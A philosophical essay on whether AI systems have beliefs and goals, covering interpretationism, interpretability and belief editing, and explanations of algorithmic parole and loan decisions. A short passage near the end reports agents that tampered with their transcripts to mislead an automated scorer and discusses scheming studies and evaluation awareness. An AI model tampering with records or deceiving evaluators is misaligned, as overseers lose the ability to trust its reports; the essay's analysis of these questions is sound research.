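If Gemini believes in one conversation that it is Qwen and in the next that it is Gemini, an observer has to decide what holds each belief. The holder could be the model, meaning the parameters that all its conversations share, or something that exists only in one conversation.

Angelou applies the intentional stance to each conversation separately and doesn't assume that anything persists between them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ascribes "quasi-beliefs", which may or may not be real beliefs, to virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. He prefers these entities to the abstract model and to the hardware that runs it. Frankish assumes the believer is a physical copy of the model on a server, but mentions that one might choose something as brief as the copy's activity during one chat.

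The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that nothing in a chatbot lasts through a conversation the way a companion would. A data centre in Vancouver may compute one reply and another in Virginia the next, and only the written record of the conversation connects them. Keeling and Street respond in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) that two computers running the same model are like exact duplicates. If a doctor handed a patient over to a colleague with identical memories and dispositions, the patient would still be dealing with the same psychology. They concede that this argument doesn't cover services that send some questions to a different model.

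Keeling and Street's more general answer is that the believer is a character that emerges from the conversation as the user and the model try to anticipate each other. To argue that the character is more than a convenient fiction, they contrast chatbots with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which one player plays a ruthless queen and another a rambling bard. One can predict that the queen will snap at the bard when he speaks out of turn, but the queen has no mind of her own, because the players' minds explain the whole game more simply. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot is different because ascribing beliefs to its character is necessary for predicting the conversation efficiently, and that on an interpretationist view this is enough for the character to have those beliefs. They present this position as plausible and don't claim to have shown that interpretationism is true.

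The experiments with Gemini suggest that the answer may vary. The secret service agent resembles Roberta's queen, because Gemini stopped playing the part when someone told it to. An observer can predict both the performance and its end by ascribing beliefs to the player. In the Qwen conversations, the character's belief about its identity predicted nearly all the replies, while the usual belief that it is Gemini predicted hardly any.

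Smolin and Wilder measured part of this in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each domain. For every case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the unknown fact, without asking for a number. They then started five new branches from the end of each piece and asked for a probability in each branch. If the belief depended only on the model and the case, the probabilities should not depend on which piece of reasoning a branch started from.

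About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The rest came from differences between answers that followed the same reasoning. Suppose that, for one Werewolf player, the average answers after the five pieces have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the answers after any one piece also have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each source then contributes half of the variance. These shares don't divide the belief itself between the conversation and the model, because they leave out whatever the model contributes to every branch alike, such as a general suspicion of that player.

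A second experiment provides better evidence about what separate conversations with one model share. The researchers had each model write 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave it all 16 prompts after each piece. They then used answers given after one piece to predict other answers, given after either the same piece or a different one about the same case. Answers from a different piece usually predicted better than chance, so separate conversations tend to start from similar beliefs. Answers from the same piece generally predicted better, sometimes much better.

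To predict the next answer in a conversation, it is therefore best to ascribe the belief to that conversation. If nothing else is known, the model's usual belief is a reasonable substitute. The experiments don't show whether the belief is better ascribed to the conversation or to the character the model plays in it, because neither model was given a character other than its usual one. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same character in many conversations and checking whether its answers in one predict its answers in another better than the model's usual beliefs do.

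## Must ascribed beliefs match something inside the system?

Smolin and Wilder inferred language models' degrees of belief from the models' answers and did not look for anything corresponding inside the models. Interpretationists see nothing wrong with this, because they think predictable behaviour is enough for a system to have beliefs. Their critics think a belief must also be an internal state that helps cause the system's behaviour. Without such a state, they say, the ascribed belief may predict what the system does but can't explain it.

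### Patterns in noisy pictures

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended what he called mild realism about beliefs, a position between Fodor's view that beliefs are definite structures in the brain and Paul Churchland's view that there are no beliefs. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by taking the chair apart, yet it helps to predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett also defined his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. This point is of no use to any science, which shows that a precise definition is not enough to make such a point worth taking seriously.

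Dennett used six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots, to explain when a pattern is real. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which produced five black bars. It also changed some of the dots at random. Transmitting such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are still there, describing them and listing the exceptions takes fewer. By his criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anybody has found that description.

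Information theory gives the size of the saving. If the program changes each dot with probability p, the most efficient way of encoding the exceptions takes on average

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits,

and a few more bits are needed to describe the bars.

| Dots changed | Bits for the exceptions | Saving over 900 bits |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
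| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 50 per cent, the bars have gone, even though the same program printed the picture.

The intentional stance can shorten descriptions of behaviour in the same way. Dennett estimated that in chess it can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. Recording one of 30 legal moves takes about 4.9 bits, but only about 1.6 if the stance reliably narrows them to three. This saving doesn't depend on anybody noticing it, so the pattern is not just an observer's interpretation.

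This criterion is easy to meet. The behaviour of a lectern that never moves is extremely compressible, but "it stays put" is a shorter description than one that mentions its desires. Compression therefore shows that the behaviour is regular. To show that the regularity is one of belief and desire, an observer would also have to compare the belief-desire description with its rivals, as Orseau and colleagues did with agent and device descriptions.

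### Fodor's inner representations

A saving in bits also doesn't show what produced the pattern. According to Fodor, a person believes it is raining if they have a representation with that meaning in an inner "language of thought", and it plays the right part in causing what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein list two of his conditions for a genuine representation: it must affect behaviour, and its effects must resemble ordinary reasoning. For example, a representation of rain, combined with a desire to stay dry, should lead someone to take an umbrella.

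In Dennett's account, Fodor would accept the pattern in people's behaviour as evidence about reality only if a hidden process contained the same pattern in pure form, which slips and errors then obscured. The printed pictures can be explained this way, because the program started with perfect bars. Dennett thought brains probably work differently. The processes behind our behaviour may contain nothing as definite as a single belief, and putting thoughts into words makes them look more definite than they are.

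In *True Believers*, he had also argued that Fodor's approach starts at the wrong end. Observers first discover that the intentional stance works on a system and then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. A state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating that system's behaviour.

This is a good reply to the demand for inner sentences, but it is less effective against the demand for causes. If somebody took an umbrella because she believed it was raining, something about her must have caused her to take it. Dennett could accept that this cause is spread over much of the brain. Whether beliefs have separate causes is then a question for experiments, which are much easier to do on neural networks than on people.

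### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect behaviour would not be enough, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation of up to an hour with a judge. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into the hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine responds sensibly to everything, but Block held that it has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking.

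Block objected to one particular kind of process, the retrieval of stored answers. He did not require intelligent beings to resemble people internally. He also imagined Martians who behave like us but whose minds work by different principles, and thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

The machine is a difficult case for interpretationism because a judge who ascribed beliefs to it would predict its replies about as well as a person's, and its conversations would contain the same real patterns. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, it has nothing to say after the hour is up. But Block could store longer conversations in it, and anyone defending the argument would then have to find some other fault in what the machine says.

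Dennett's *True Believers*, published the same year, reaches a different answer. A system with a separate stored response for every situation would suffer a combinatorial explosion. Suppose a judge can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn. After 20 turns, the machine needs a reply for each of 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ sequences, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Anything of manageable size that converses this well must work out its replies from more compact principles. Block accepted that nobody could build his machine, but held that it only had to be conceivable, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. He is right about that, but Dennett's argument shows that good conversation is evidence about the internal workings of any system that could actually exist.

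Language models can't be complete lookup tables either. With 1,000 possible remarks per turn, there are 10¹² possible sequences after four turns, more than five times the number of parameters in GPT-3. But a system can fall between a lookup table and a reasoner. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a finding that Othello-GPT chooses its moves partly by applying a large collection of narrow rules to the board position. The argument from size doesn't rule out this kind of system, which could predict well on familiar boards and fail on unusual ones.

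### Representations and dispositions to act

Nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have both. They find strong evidence of representations. Their five tests for representations are whether inner states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

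The experiments on Othello-GPT bear on most of these tests. The model did equally well on games with openings left out of its training data, so it had not just memorised games. The evidence about structure comes from other models. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples that matched names of reddish colours with numerical colour codes, and it could then work out codes for blues. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama-2 models.

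However, Vafa and colleagues found that models can pass the usual tests without having coherent internal maps, and other researchers found that models that had learned "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but very complex and sensitive to context. They also admit that the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them. Much of the evidence comes from different models, so it better supports the claim that language models can represent the world than the claim that any particular model passes all five tests.

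They are much less sure about dispositions to act. A model that only produces text might seem unable to do enough to have desires, but they don't accept this, since a person who could act only through text could still have them. They are also impressed by coding agents, which divide a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But they see three complications:

- Users set the agents' goals.
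- Many agents start each session without any memory of earlier ones.
- Pre-training, fine-tuning, system prompts and users all influence behaviour, without a clear order of priority among the resulting goals.

The first complication is the weakest, since people also pursue goals that others have given them.

They think the most serious threat is that small changes to a prompt can change what a model does. They consider two replies. The first is that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varying answers. The first reply is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that answers within a conversation fit together better than answers from different conversations. The second needs an independent way to identify the goal, because otherwise an observer could explain any answer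 by saying the model thought it would please the user.

### Does indispensability show that agency is real?

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025), a philosopher at LMU Munich, objects that Dennett makes agency depend too much on interpretation. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as the definition of an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

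List compares agency with gravity. Physicists explain how physical systems behave by assuming that there is gravity, and this is evidence that gravity exists. Similarly, if people can explain an AI system well only by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals, this is evidence that it really is one. List thinks we have good reasons to treat many AI systems this way.

But the explanation may be indispensable only for people. Nozick's Martians could calculate what a language model will do without ascribing beliefs to it. List answers that a low-level description misses things that a higher-level one captures. Software engineers, for example, have to talk about applications and not just about electricity in microchips. That is true, but describing an application by what it does belongs to the design stance. The example supports higher-level descriptions in general, but ascribing beliefs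 and goals needs a separate argument.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how often a system without beliefs or goals would seem to need this kind of explanation. To take invented figures, if 90 per cent of agents and only 1 per cent of other systems seemed to need it, finding that a system seems to need it would multiply the odds that it is an agent by 90. But language models learn from text written by people who have beliefs and goals, so even a model that had neither might write as if it did. If 60 per cent of such imitators seemed to need the explanation, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.5. The case for gravity does not face this problem, because the planets were not trained to move as if gravity acted on them.

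List's version does handle Block's machine better than a definition would. A judge might find it impossible to explain the machine's replies without ascribing beliefs to it. List can say that this impossibility was misleading evidence of belief, which the judge should reconsider after seeing the machine's stored conversations.

List gives a stronger argument based on causes. Suppose someone raises her arm to vote. List calls her intention a difference-making cause if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would have raised her arm in similar circumstances with the same intention. Her exact brain state usually fails the first condition, because a slightly different state would have led to the same vote. Whether intentions meet both conditions is a fact about the person, not about an observer's limits. Researchers could test this in an AI system by changing the supposed belief or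 goal and observing whether the system acts differently, but they would first have to find that belief or goal.

### Logging a system's beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes looking directly for internal states that match ascribed beliefs and goals. Propositional interpretability explains a system by its propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Researchers must identify the whole proposition and not only the active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. They must also identify the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one.

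The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, an automatic record of a system's most relevant attitudes as they change. His example is a chess program, whose log could contain these entries:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win the game |
| Judgement, held with probability 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| Action | The queen moves to f8 |

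A reader can find the reason for the move in the log, but wouldn't find it in a list of the program's calculations. Chalmers would also like the log to show which earlier attitudes led to later ones, and which mechanisms produced them. Without the mechanisms, the log might be the same for Block's machine and a thinking person.

A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible, since anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or searching for those that meet some criterion. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the temporary activations, and beliefs the system has but isn't using would be in the parameters.

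A harder problem is that no complete theory explains what gives an inner state its content. In some theories, content depends on what the state carries information about, and in others, on how the system uses the state. Chalmers notes that the first kind works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that the second often leaves the content undetermined. If Dennett is right that two interpretations can fit a system equally well with no further fact to decide between them, the system has no unique log. Researchers might still agree on the entries that matter for predicting its next action.

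Many philosophers also think that content depends on a system's surroundings, so that a state is about water only if it is suitably connected to water. A log based on the network alone would then be incomplete. Chalmers suggests fixing this with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which usually explain the system's behaviour just as well.

Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that researchers can begin work without settling whether AI systems have one. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of raising it to 70. Discovering that a model has such goals would therefore not show that it wants anything in the way a person does.

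### How far present methods get

Probes are the most direct method for beliefs, but researchers usually have to train a separate one for each proposition, using cases where they know whether it is true. Feng and colleagues partly overcame this by combining probes. One detects names in a model's activity, another detects countries, and a third matches each name to its country, so the combination can decode "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds this suggestive, though it works only for a fixed set of topics and doesn't identify goals.

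Anthropic's method of dividing a network's activity into features needs no list of topics in advance. In 2024, it produced 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, with only around a hundred active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, but Claude itself provided the interpretations. Most of these features correspond at best to concepts, such as Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than propositions. One is active when the model flatters someone, but this doesn't show that flattery is the model's goal, or even that the model has the concept of flattery, since people can flatter without thinking about it.

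A chain of thought already consists of propositions, and sometimes mentions goals and probabilities. But Chalmers points out that it can leave out important attitudes and give false reasons for an answer. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a newer method, activation oracles, which trains a language model to answer ordinary questions about another network's activity. This comes closer to an open-ended log, but researchers still need to check that the answers come from the activity and are not plausible guesses.

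### Editing beliefs and plans

Chalmers describes an early experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) edited what looked like a belief. They located activity in a middle layer of a language model that helped it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if it believed the tower was there. But when other researchers gave it the beginning of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower had moved would have made that connection, so the edit changed something narrower than an ordinary belief.

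In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Features for Texas were active while it produced this answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The ascribed belief that Dallas is in Texas explains both results, because a system that believed Dallas was in California, and knew its state capitals, would answer "Sacramento". The replacement would not have this effect on a model that had only memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions about Dallas.

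The same researchers also edited something like a plan. The model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" were active, and it wrote a line that ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the line ended with "habit" instead. When they added features for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". The rest of the line changed to suit the new ending, as an observer would have predicted by ascribing to the model an intention to end on a particular word.

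These results satisfy the first of List's two conditions, because changing the inner state changed what the model did. They are weaker evidence for the second, which is that the same state would lead to the same action in other circumstances. The plan also lasted only one line of verse. To find a more lasting goal, researchers would have to edit one state in an agent and see the agent choose different means in many tasks.

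Failed edits are harder to interpret. When Arghal and colleagues edited a model's map of a grid, the model's moves did not change. But they altered only one layer at a time, so the model may have been using another copy of the map.

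## Do explanations by purpose help the people a system affects?

Researchers who can edit a model's internal activity can check whether a belief ascribed to the model matches something inside it. A prisoner whose parole depends on a computer's risk score can't do this, and mainly wants to know whether the score was justified. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough to judge this, as long as it predicts what the system does.

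Zerilli's argument is about explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine learning systems understandable. Ideally, an explanation would be complete, faithful to how the system computes its answers, and intelligible to the person the decision affects. With large neural networks, researchers often have to give up completeness, and sometimes faithfulness, to make an explanation intelligible. Zerilli thinks this is broadly the right approach when people want to evaluate a decision, though critics see it as a failing of the field.

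### Machines in the place of officials

Zerilli thinks that when a machine replaces a parole board or a loan officer, people should by default hold it to the same standards. Officials explain their decisions by what they believed and wanted. A judge may give a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is remorseful and wants to rehabilitate him, and people don't expect her to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli also argues that brains are at least as hard to understand as neural networks, so opacity alone is no reason to demand more of the machine.

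Zerilli then argues that such explanations would be good enough even if people didn't already use them, because they are brief and predictive. He imagines a council that bans tall buildings. Residents would learn far more from being told that the council wants to preserve recreational facilities and believes the ban will protect them than from seeing scans of its members' brains. Prediction matters because it lets people check the explanation. If certain factors led to a decision, they should lead to it again, so an observer who knows them should predict new decisions much better than chance.

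An explanation of this kind gives reasons that someone who knows about fair sentencing or prudent lending can evaluate, but it doesn't show that a decision was right.

It is less clear how accurate the predictions must be. Zerilli asks that explanations of a machine's decisions predict those decisions at least as well as officials' explanations predict their own. He admits that it may be impossible to measure how well officials' explanations predict their decisions, and that they may predict them badly. If they do, the comparison justifies only a low standard for machines, and one could just as well conclude that people should demand better explanations from officials.

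### Predicting a parole score

Zerilli's main example is the small network that takes in 80 facts about an offender and assigns a risk score. He treats these facts as beliefs that the user feeds in, and the generalisations that the network learned in training as built-in beliefs. Very crudely, he supposes that the network has learned three rules:

- An offender is high-risk if the offence is above category 8 in seriousness, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the offender is over 21. Otherwise the offender is low-risk.
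- An offender is high-risk if the number of recorded episodes is above some limit. Otherwise the offender is low-risk.
- An offender who has behaved well is low-risk, and any other is high-risk.

Now suppose that a well-behaved 18-year-old has committed a first offence, of category 7. Zerilli predicts that the network will classify him as low-risk. All three rules lead to this result, if one episode is within the limit. The prediction becomes harder for other prisoners:

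| Prisoner | Seriousness and age | Episodes | Behaviour | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, category 7, one episode, behaved well | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 30, category 9, one episode, behaved well | High | Low | Low | Unclear |
| 18, category 9, many episodes, behaved well | Low | High | Low | Unclear |

For the second and third prisoners, an observer would need to know how the network weighs the rules against each other. Zerilli notes that an explanation of one decision may not hold for others and may contradict the system's other beliefs. If so, a short list of beliefs predicts the easy scores but not the scores of prisoners for whom the rules conflict, who are the most likely to dispute them.

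To answer the worry that his example is too simple, Zerilli cites Dressel and Farid's 2018 study of a risk tool that American agencies used. On his reading, the tool used 137 variables, but one could predict its output from just an offender's age and number of previous convictions. As far as he knows, the tool was not a neural network, but he only wants to show that attributing a few beliefs to a system can be enough to predict much of what it does.

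For this purpose, the two variables have to predict the tool's scores, not just predict reoffending as accurately as the tool does. Two methods could each predict correctly for 65 of the same 100 prisoners and still disagree about 70 of them, if they were never wrong about the same person. Someone who knew only the simple method would then often be wrong about what the tool would do.

A person can sometimes challenge a system's decision without being able to predict many of its other decisions. Suppose a tool associates high criminality with Hispanic heritage and with having a sibling convicted for union picketing. Zerilli points out that knowing these two beliefs would be enough to contest the legality of a score based on them. This is the most convincing part of his case, because the objection doesn't depend on how the rest of the network works.

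### Does the tool's goal explain anything?

Explaining a system by its beliefs also requires attributing a goal to it, and the risk tool's goal seems empty. A chess program works towards checkmate, and a thermostat brings the room back to 22 degrees when the temperature changes. The risk tool only reproduces the kinds of response it learned from its training data. Zerilli considers the objection that if the tool "wants" to do this, its goal is just to do what it does.

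Zerilli replies that beliefs alone don't predict a decision. A parole officer may believe that certain attributes make reoffending likely, but to predict the officer's decision, an observer also has to know that the officer's job is to assess risk and that he is trying to do it honestly. An officer with a secret connection to a prisoner may recommend release despite these beliefs. Zerilli argues that a machine learning system has no such ulterior motives, so it is safe to assume that its goal is to act on its beliefs about risk. He concedes that this makes its desires rather trivial compared with its beliefs.

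The example of the corrupt officer shows why goals matter in explaining people, whose goals vary. If the tool's goal never varies, an observer can get the same information from what it is deployed to do, which is to score prisoners' risk. Zerilli himself refers here to the tool's "broader purpose or function". The explanation therefore works equally well from the design stance. The rule about category 8 and age 21 predicts the same scores even if one calls it a belief.

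Zerilli accepts that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs or goals may also be sufficient, if it is equally brief and accurate. His argument is a better defence of short, predictive explanations in general than of the intentional stance.

### Explanations after the fact

Many methods in explainable AI produce post hoc explanations, which are simplified models of an existing system. A local method explains one decision at a time, and may do so by changing only one feature of a case and measuring how much the decision changes.

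One such method, LIME, revealed that a network distinguishing wolves from huskies relied on snow, which was usually behind the wolves in the training pictures but not the huskies. Zerilli restates this explanation as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Since snow isn't a property of wolves, anyone can see that the decision was unjustified. Similarly, a program may explain why it classified a tumour as malignant by showing similar malignant tumours, much as a doctor refers to earlier cases.

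The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected in 2019 that post hoc explanations are not fully faithful to the original model. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended models that people can interpret directly. Zerilli replies that an explanation can simplify and idealise a great deal as long as it reliably tracks the system's behaviour.

Zerilli's own example shows why this is not always enough. Suppose a risk model uses criminal history and age but not race, and both correlate with race in the data. A post hoc explanation might cite race as the reason for a high score. Zerilli calls this somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicts the scores.

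Suppose the tool gives a high score to every prisoner with more than three convictions, which is true of 800 of the 1,000 prisoners in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. An explanation that cites only the group is right about 1,600 of the 2,000 prisoners. But if a prisoner from group A has four convictions on file and one was entered by mistake, he could lower his score by correcting his record, and the explanation gives him no reason to check it.

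Zerilli also says that knowing why a decision was made requires knowing that the factors cited actually influenced it. In this example, group membership predicts the score without having been one of those factors. An explanation can therefore meet one of his two requirements without meeting the other. Rudin's objection holds when someone wants to appeal a particular decision, but the unfaithful explanation would still be useful to an investigator who wanted to know whether the tool put group A at a disadvantage.

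Zerilli acknowledges other weaknesses in post hoc methods. If many features contribute equally to a decision, a list short enough to understand easily won't predict reliably. Critics of LIME also ask how far from the original case its explanations apply, and very small changes can distort those explanations.

Dressel and Farid's finding, as Zerilli reads it, may even support Rudin. If age and previous convictions predict what a tool with 137 variables will do, an agency could instead use and publish a rule based on those two factors, and nobody would need a post hoc explanation. This wouldn't help with tasks such as recognising tumours in pictures, for which a short rule may not exist.

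### When a system gives its own reasons

Beliefs and desires support predictions only if the agent is rational and truthful. Zerilli sees no problem in assuming this of supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, because they are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is plausible for a classifier that outputs only a score, since it offers no reasons of its own and any explanation comes from the people who study it. But a language model in the same job could write a defence of its decision, and we would need evidence before assuming that the defence was honest.

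In 2026, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with their transcripts to mislead an automated scorer. These agents were not making parole decisions, but an investigator who assumed they were acting in good faith would have misunderstood what they were doing.

People can also infer too much from such behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that many studies of AI "scheming" describe models as having beliefs, preferences and goals without results that support this language. In one study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The models answered correctly more often than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice, unprompted, that it is taking one.

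Zerilli's argument requires only analogues of beliefs and desires, which are states that help predict a machine's behaviour in the same way that beliefs and desires help predict a person's. A language model with such states could also have an analogue of a motive to deceive, and nothing in his argument rules that out. Smith and colleagues point out that an agent without beliefs can't really mislead anyone. A defender of Zerilli might use this to argue that language models are incapable of deception, but it wouldn't show that they lack the analogue of a motive to deceive.

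Stated reasons can also be wrong without any deception. GPT-4 gave the lowest possible difficulty rating to fifteen questions it had just answered incorrectly, and deception isn't needed to explain this.

Zerilli's emphasis on prediction suggests a way to test stated reasons without relying on good faith. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and generates the explanation that the applicant's income was below 30,000 euros. An examiner can resubmit the same application with the income changed to 35,000. If the model rejects it again, low income was not the only obstacle. Repeating this with many applications would show how well the stated reasons predict the decisions. Smith and colleagues consider it at least conceivable that a system could be well described as having beliefs even if researchers can't easily find representations of those beliefs inside it. The test would still work for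 such a system.

### When Zerilli asks for a deeper explanation

Zerilli wants an explanation from the design stance when the belief explanation doesn't predict reliably, and when engineers need to prevent malfunctions or improve a system. He also suggests that simpler systems generally need deeper explanations, because what they do hardly resembles making a decision. This rule could perversely let an authority avoid having to explain a simple points system in full by buying a neural network instead.

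It is more difficult when people know a system's reason but don't know what to make of it. Zerilli describes a system that found a correlation between asthma and recovery from pneumonia. Asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients probably recover more often because hospitals treat them more aggressively. If a hospital gave these patients less care because the system classified them as low-risk, it would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

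Saying that the system believes asthma goes with recovery is a brief explanation, and it predicts the system's output. But to evaluate a decision based on that belief, one has to know how hospitals treat asthmatics, which examining the network alone would not reveal. For some surprising correlations, nobody can find a third factor, like hospital treatment, that explains them. Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss these correlations just because they are surprising, but he accepts that a reviewer may then be unable to judge whether the decision was justified. An applicant whose explanation cited such a correlation would be in the same position.

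### What people like in an explanation

Zerilli's argument is about what an explanation should contain, and it leaves open which explanations people find helpful. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied this with animated traffic scenes. They showed 54 people in the United States seven scenes each, from a set of 14, and asked them to write about the behaviour of a blue car in four ways:

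- describe what the car did;
- explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose);
- explain how it was influenced to take them (mechanism);
- describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently (counterfactual).

Another 382 people then rated all the responses except the plain descriptions. Each person rated 13 responses to one scene on five-point scales, and each response received five to seven ratings. The researchers measured a response's quality by averaging its ratings for how satisfying, complete and detailed it was.

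Responses to the purpose and mechanism instructions scored about equally well, and both scored slightly higher than the counterfactual ones, by an estimated 0.09 for purpose and 0.10 for mechanism. In one scene, the car turned right and stopped for pedestrians. A response saying that the car wanted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8, and one saying that the pedestrians and the sharp turn had influenced the car scored 4.78.

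The comparison with counterfactuals was not quite fair, because people were told to explain what the car had done when writing about purpose and mechanism, but to change the scene when writing counterfactuals. Some of the resulting counterfactuals, such as one about the car hitting the pedestrians, were hardly explanations.

Raters also judged how much each response seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions, whatever its writer had been instructed to do. Responses that scored higher on this were also rated as better, and this score predicted quality ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured. However, the same people gave both ratings, so someone who liked a response may have been more generous on both scales. The researchers also found at least two kinds of explanation in 73 per cent of the responses.

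Gyevnar and colleagues count functions and purposes together with desires and intentions, so these findings don't show that people prefer the intentional stance to the design stance. "The car stopped to let the pedestrians cross" could mean that the car wanted to let them cross or that its designers made it stop in such situations.

Half of the writers read that the blue car was self-driving, while the others read only that it was a car. The two groups' responses didn't differ significantly in how good they seemed or how much they appeared to be about goals. But the questions about quality always called the car self-driving, so the experiment didn't test whether raters would judge the same explanation differently if they thought a person was driving.

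### Liking an explanation and predicting the system

Gyevnar and colleagues measured satisfaction and trust but leave open whether explanations by purpose help people predict what a self-driving car will do. An explanation's effect on satisfaction and trust can differ from its effect on prediction, as an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne helps to show. Participants saw an algorithm's decisions about whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some read that drinking five units had put a person over the limit, others read that the person would have been under the limit after three units, and the rest received no explanation.

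People found the counterfactual about three units more satisfying than the statement about five. Gyevnar and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations also do more to improve predictions. In this case, that might be because the counterfactual lets a reader infer more. From the statement about five units, a reader can infer that the same person would be over the limit after six. The counterfactual also implies that the person would be under it after two. An explanation by purpose, for example that the algorithm is for keeping drunk drivers off the road, may be true and satisfying but doesn't indicate where the limit is.

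Explanations by purpose could be more informative when the system is a car. Someone who knows that the car stopped to avoid hitting pedestrians can also expect it to stop for a cyclist or brake earlier on a wet road. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may like such explanations because a goal stays the same when circumstances change. If a road is closed, a car with the goal of reaching a destination will take another route. Researchers could test whether these explanations help by asking people who have read them, and a comparison group who have read no explanation, to predict the car's behaviour in new scenes.

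The parole network is more like the alcohol test than the car. Knowing that the network is for assessing risk doesn't help a prisoner predict a score, but knowing the rule about seriousness and age does.

### What affected people ask

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let people choose what they wanted to know. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers, about one of two systems. One was an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment, which a company had developed for Austria's public employment agency but the agency never put into use. The other was a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls.

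The researchers asked each participant to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, participants could ask questions during two 15-minute periods, and a researcher answered them in person. For the second period, participants also received a list of questions that AI practitioners had asked in an earlier study.

The researchers sorted the questions by stance. Questions from what they call the mechanical stance were about technical details, such as the amount of training data, and often came from the list. Those from the design stance were about functions and use, such as whether to wear the wristband day and night. Questions from the intentional stance were about aims and values. One participant asked how the employment algorithm would benefit society, and another asked who could guarantee that nobody would be forced to use the wristband.

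Many of the intentional questions were about the institution that would deploy the system. Participants wanted to know, for example, what the employment agency was trying to achieve, not what the algorithm believed or desired. Schmude and colleagues allow for this by defining the intentional stance more broadly than Dennett does, in terms of the human aims built into a system. In Dennett's terms, these participants took the intentional stance towards the agency and asked about the algorithm's deployment function. Zerilli's explanation of a risk score would not have answered their questions, because it rests on the assumption that the tool's purpose is acceptable.

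One exchange does support Zerilli. A counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the algorithm, and learned that this variable also stood in for a person's place of residence. She called it "quite discriminatory". She objected on the basis of one factor, without knowing how the rest of the algorithm worked.

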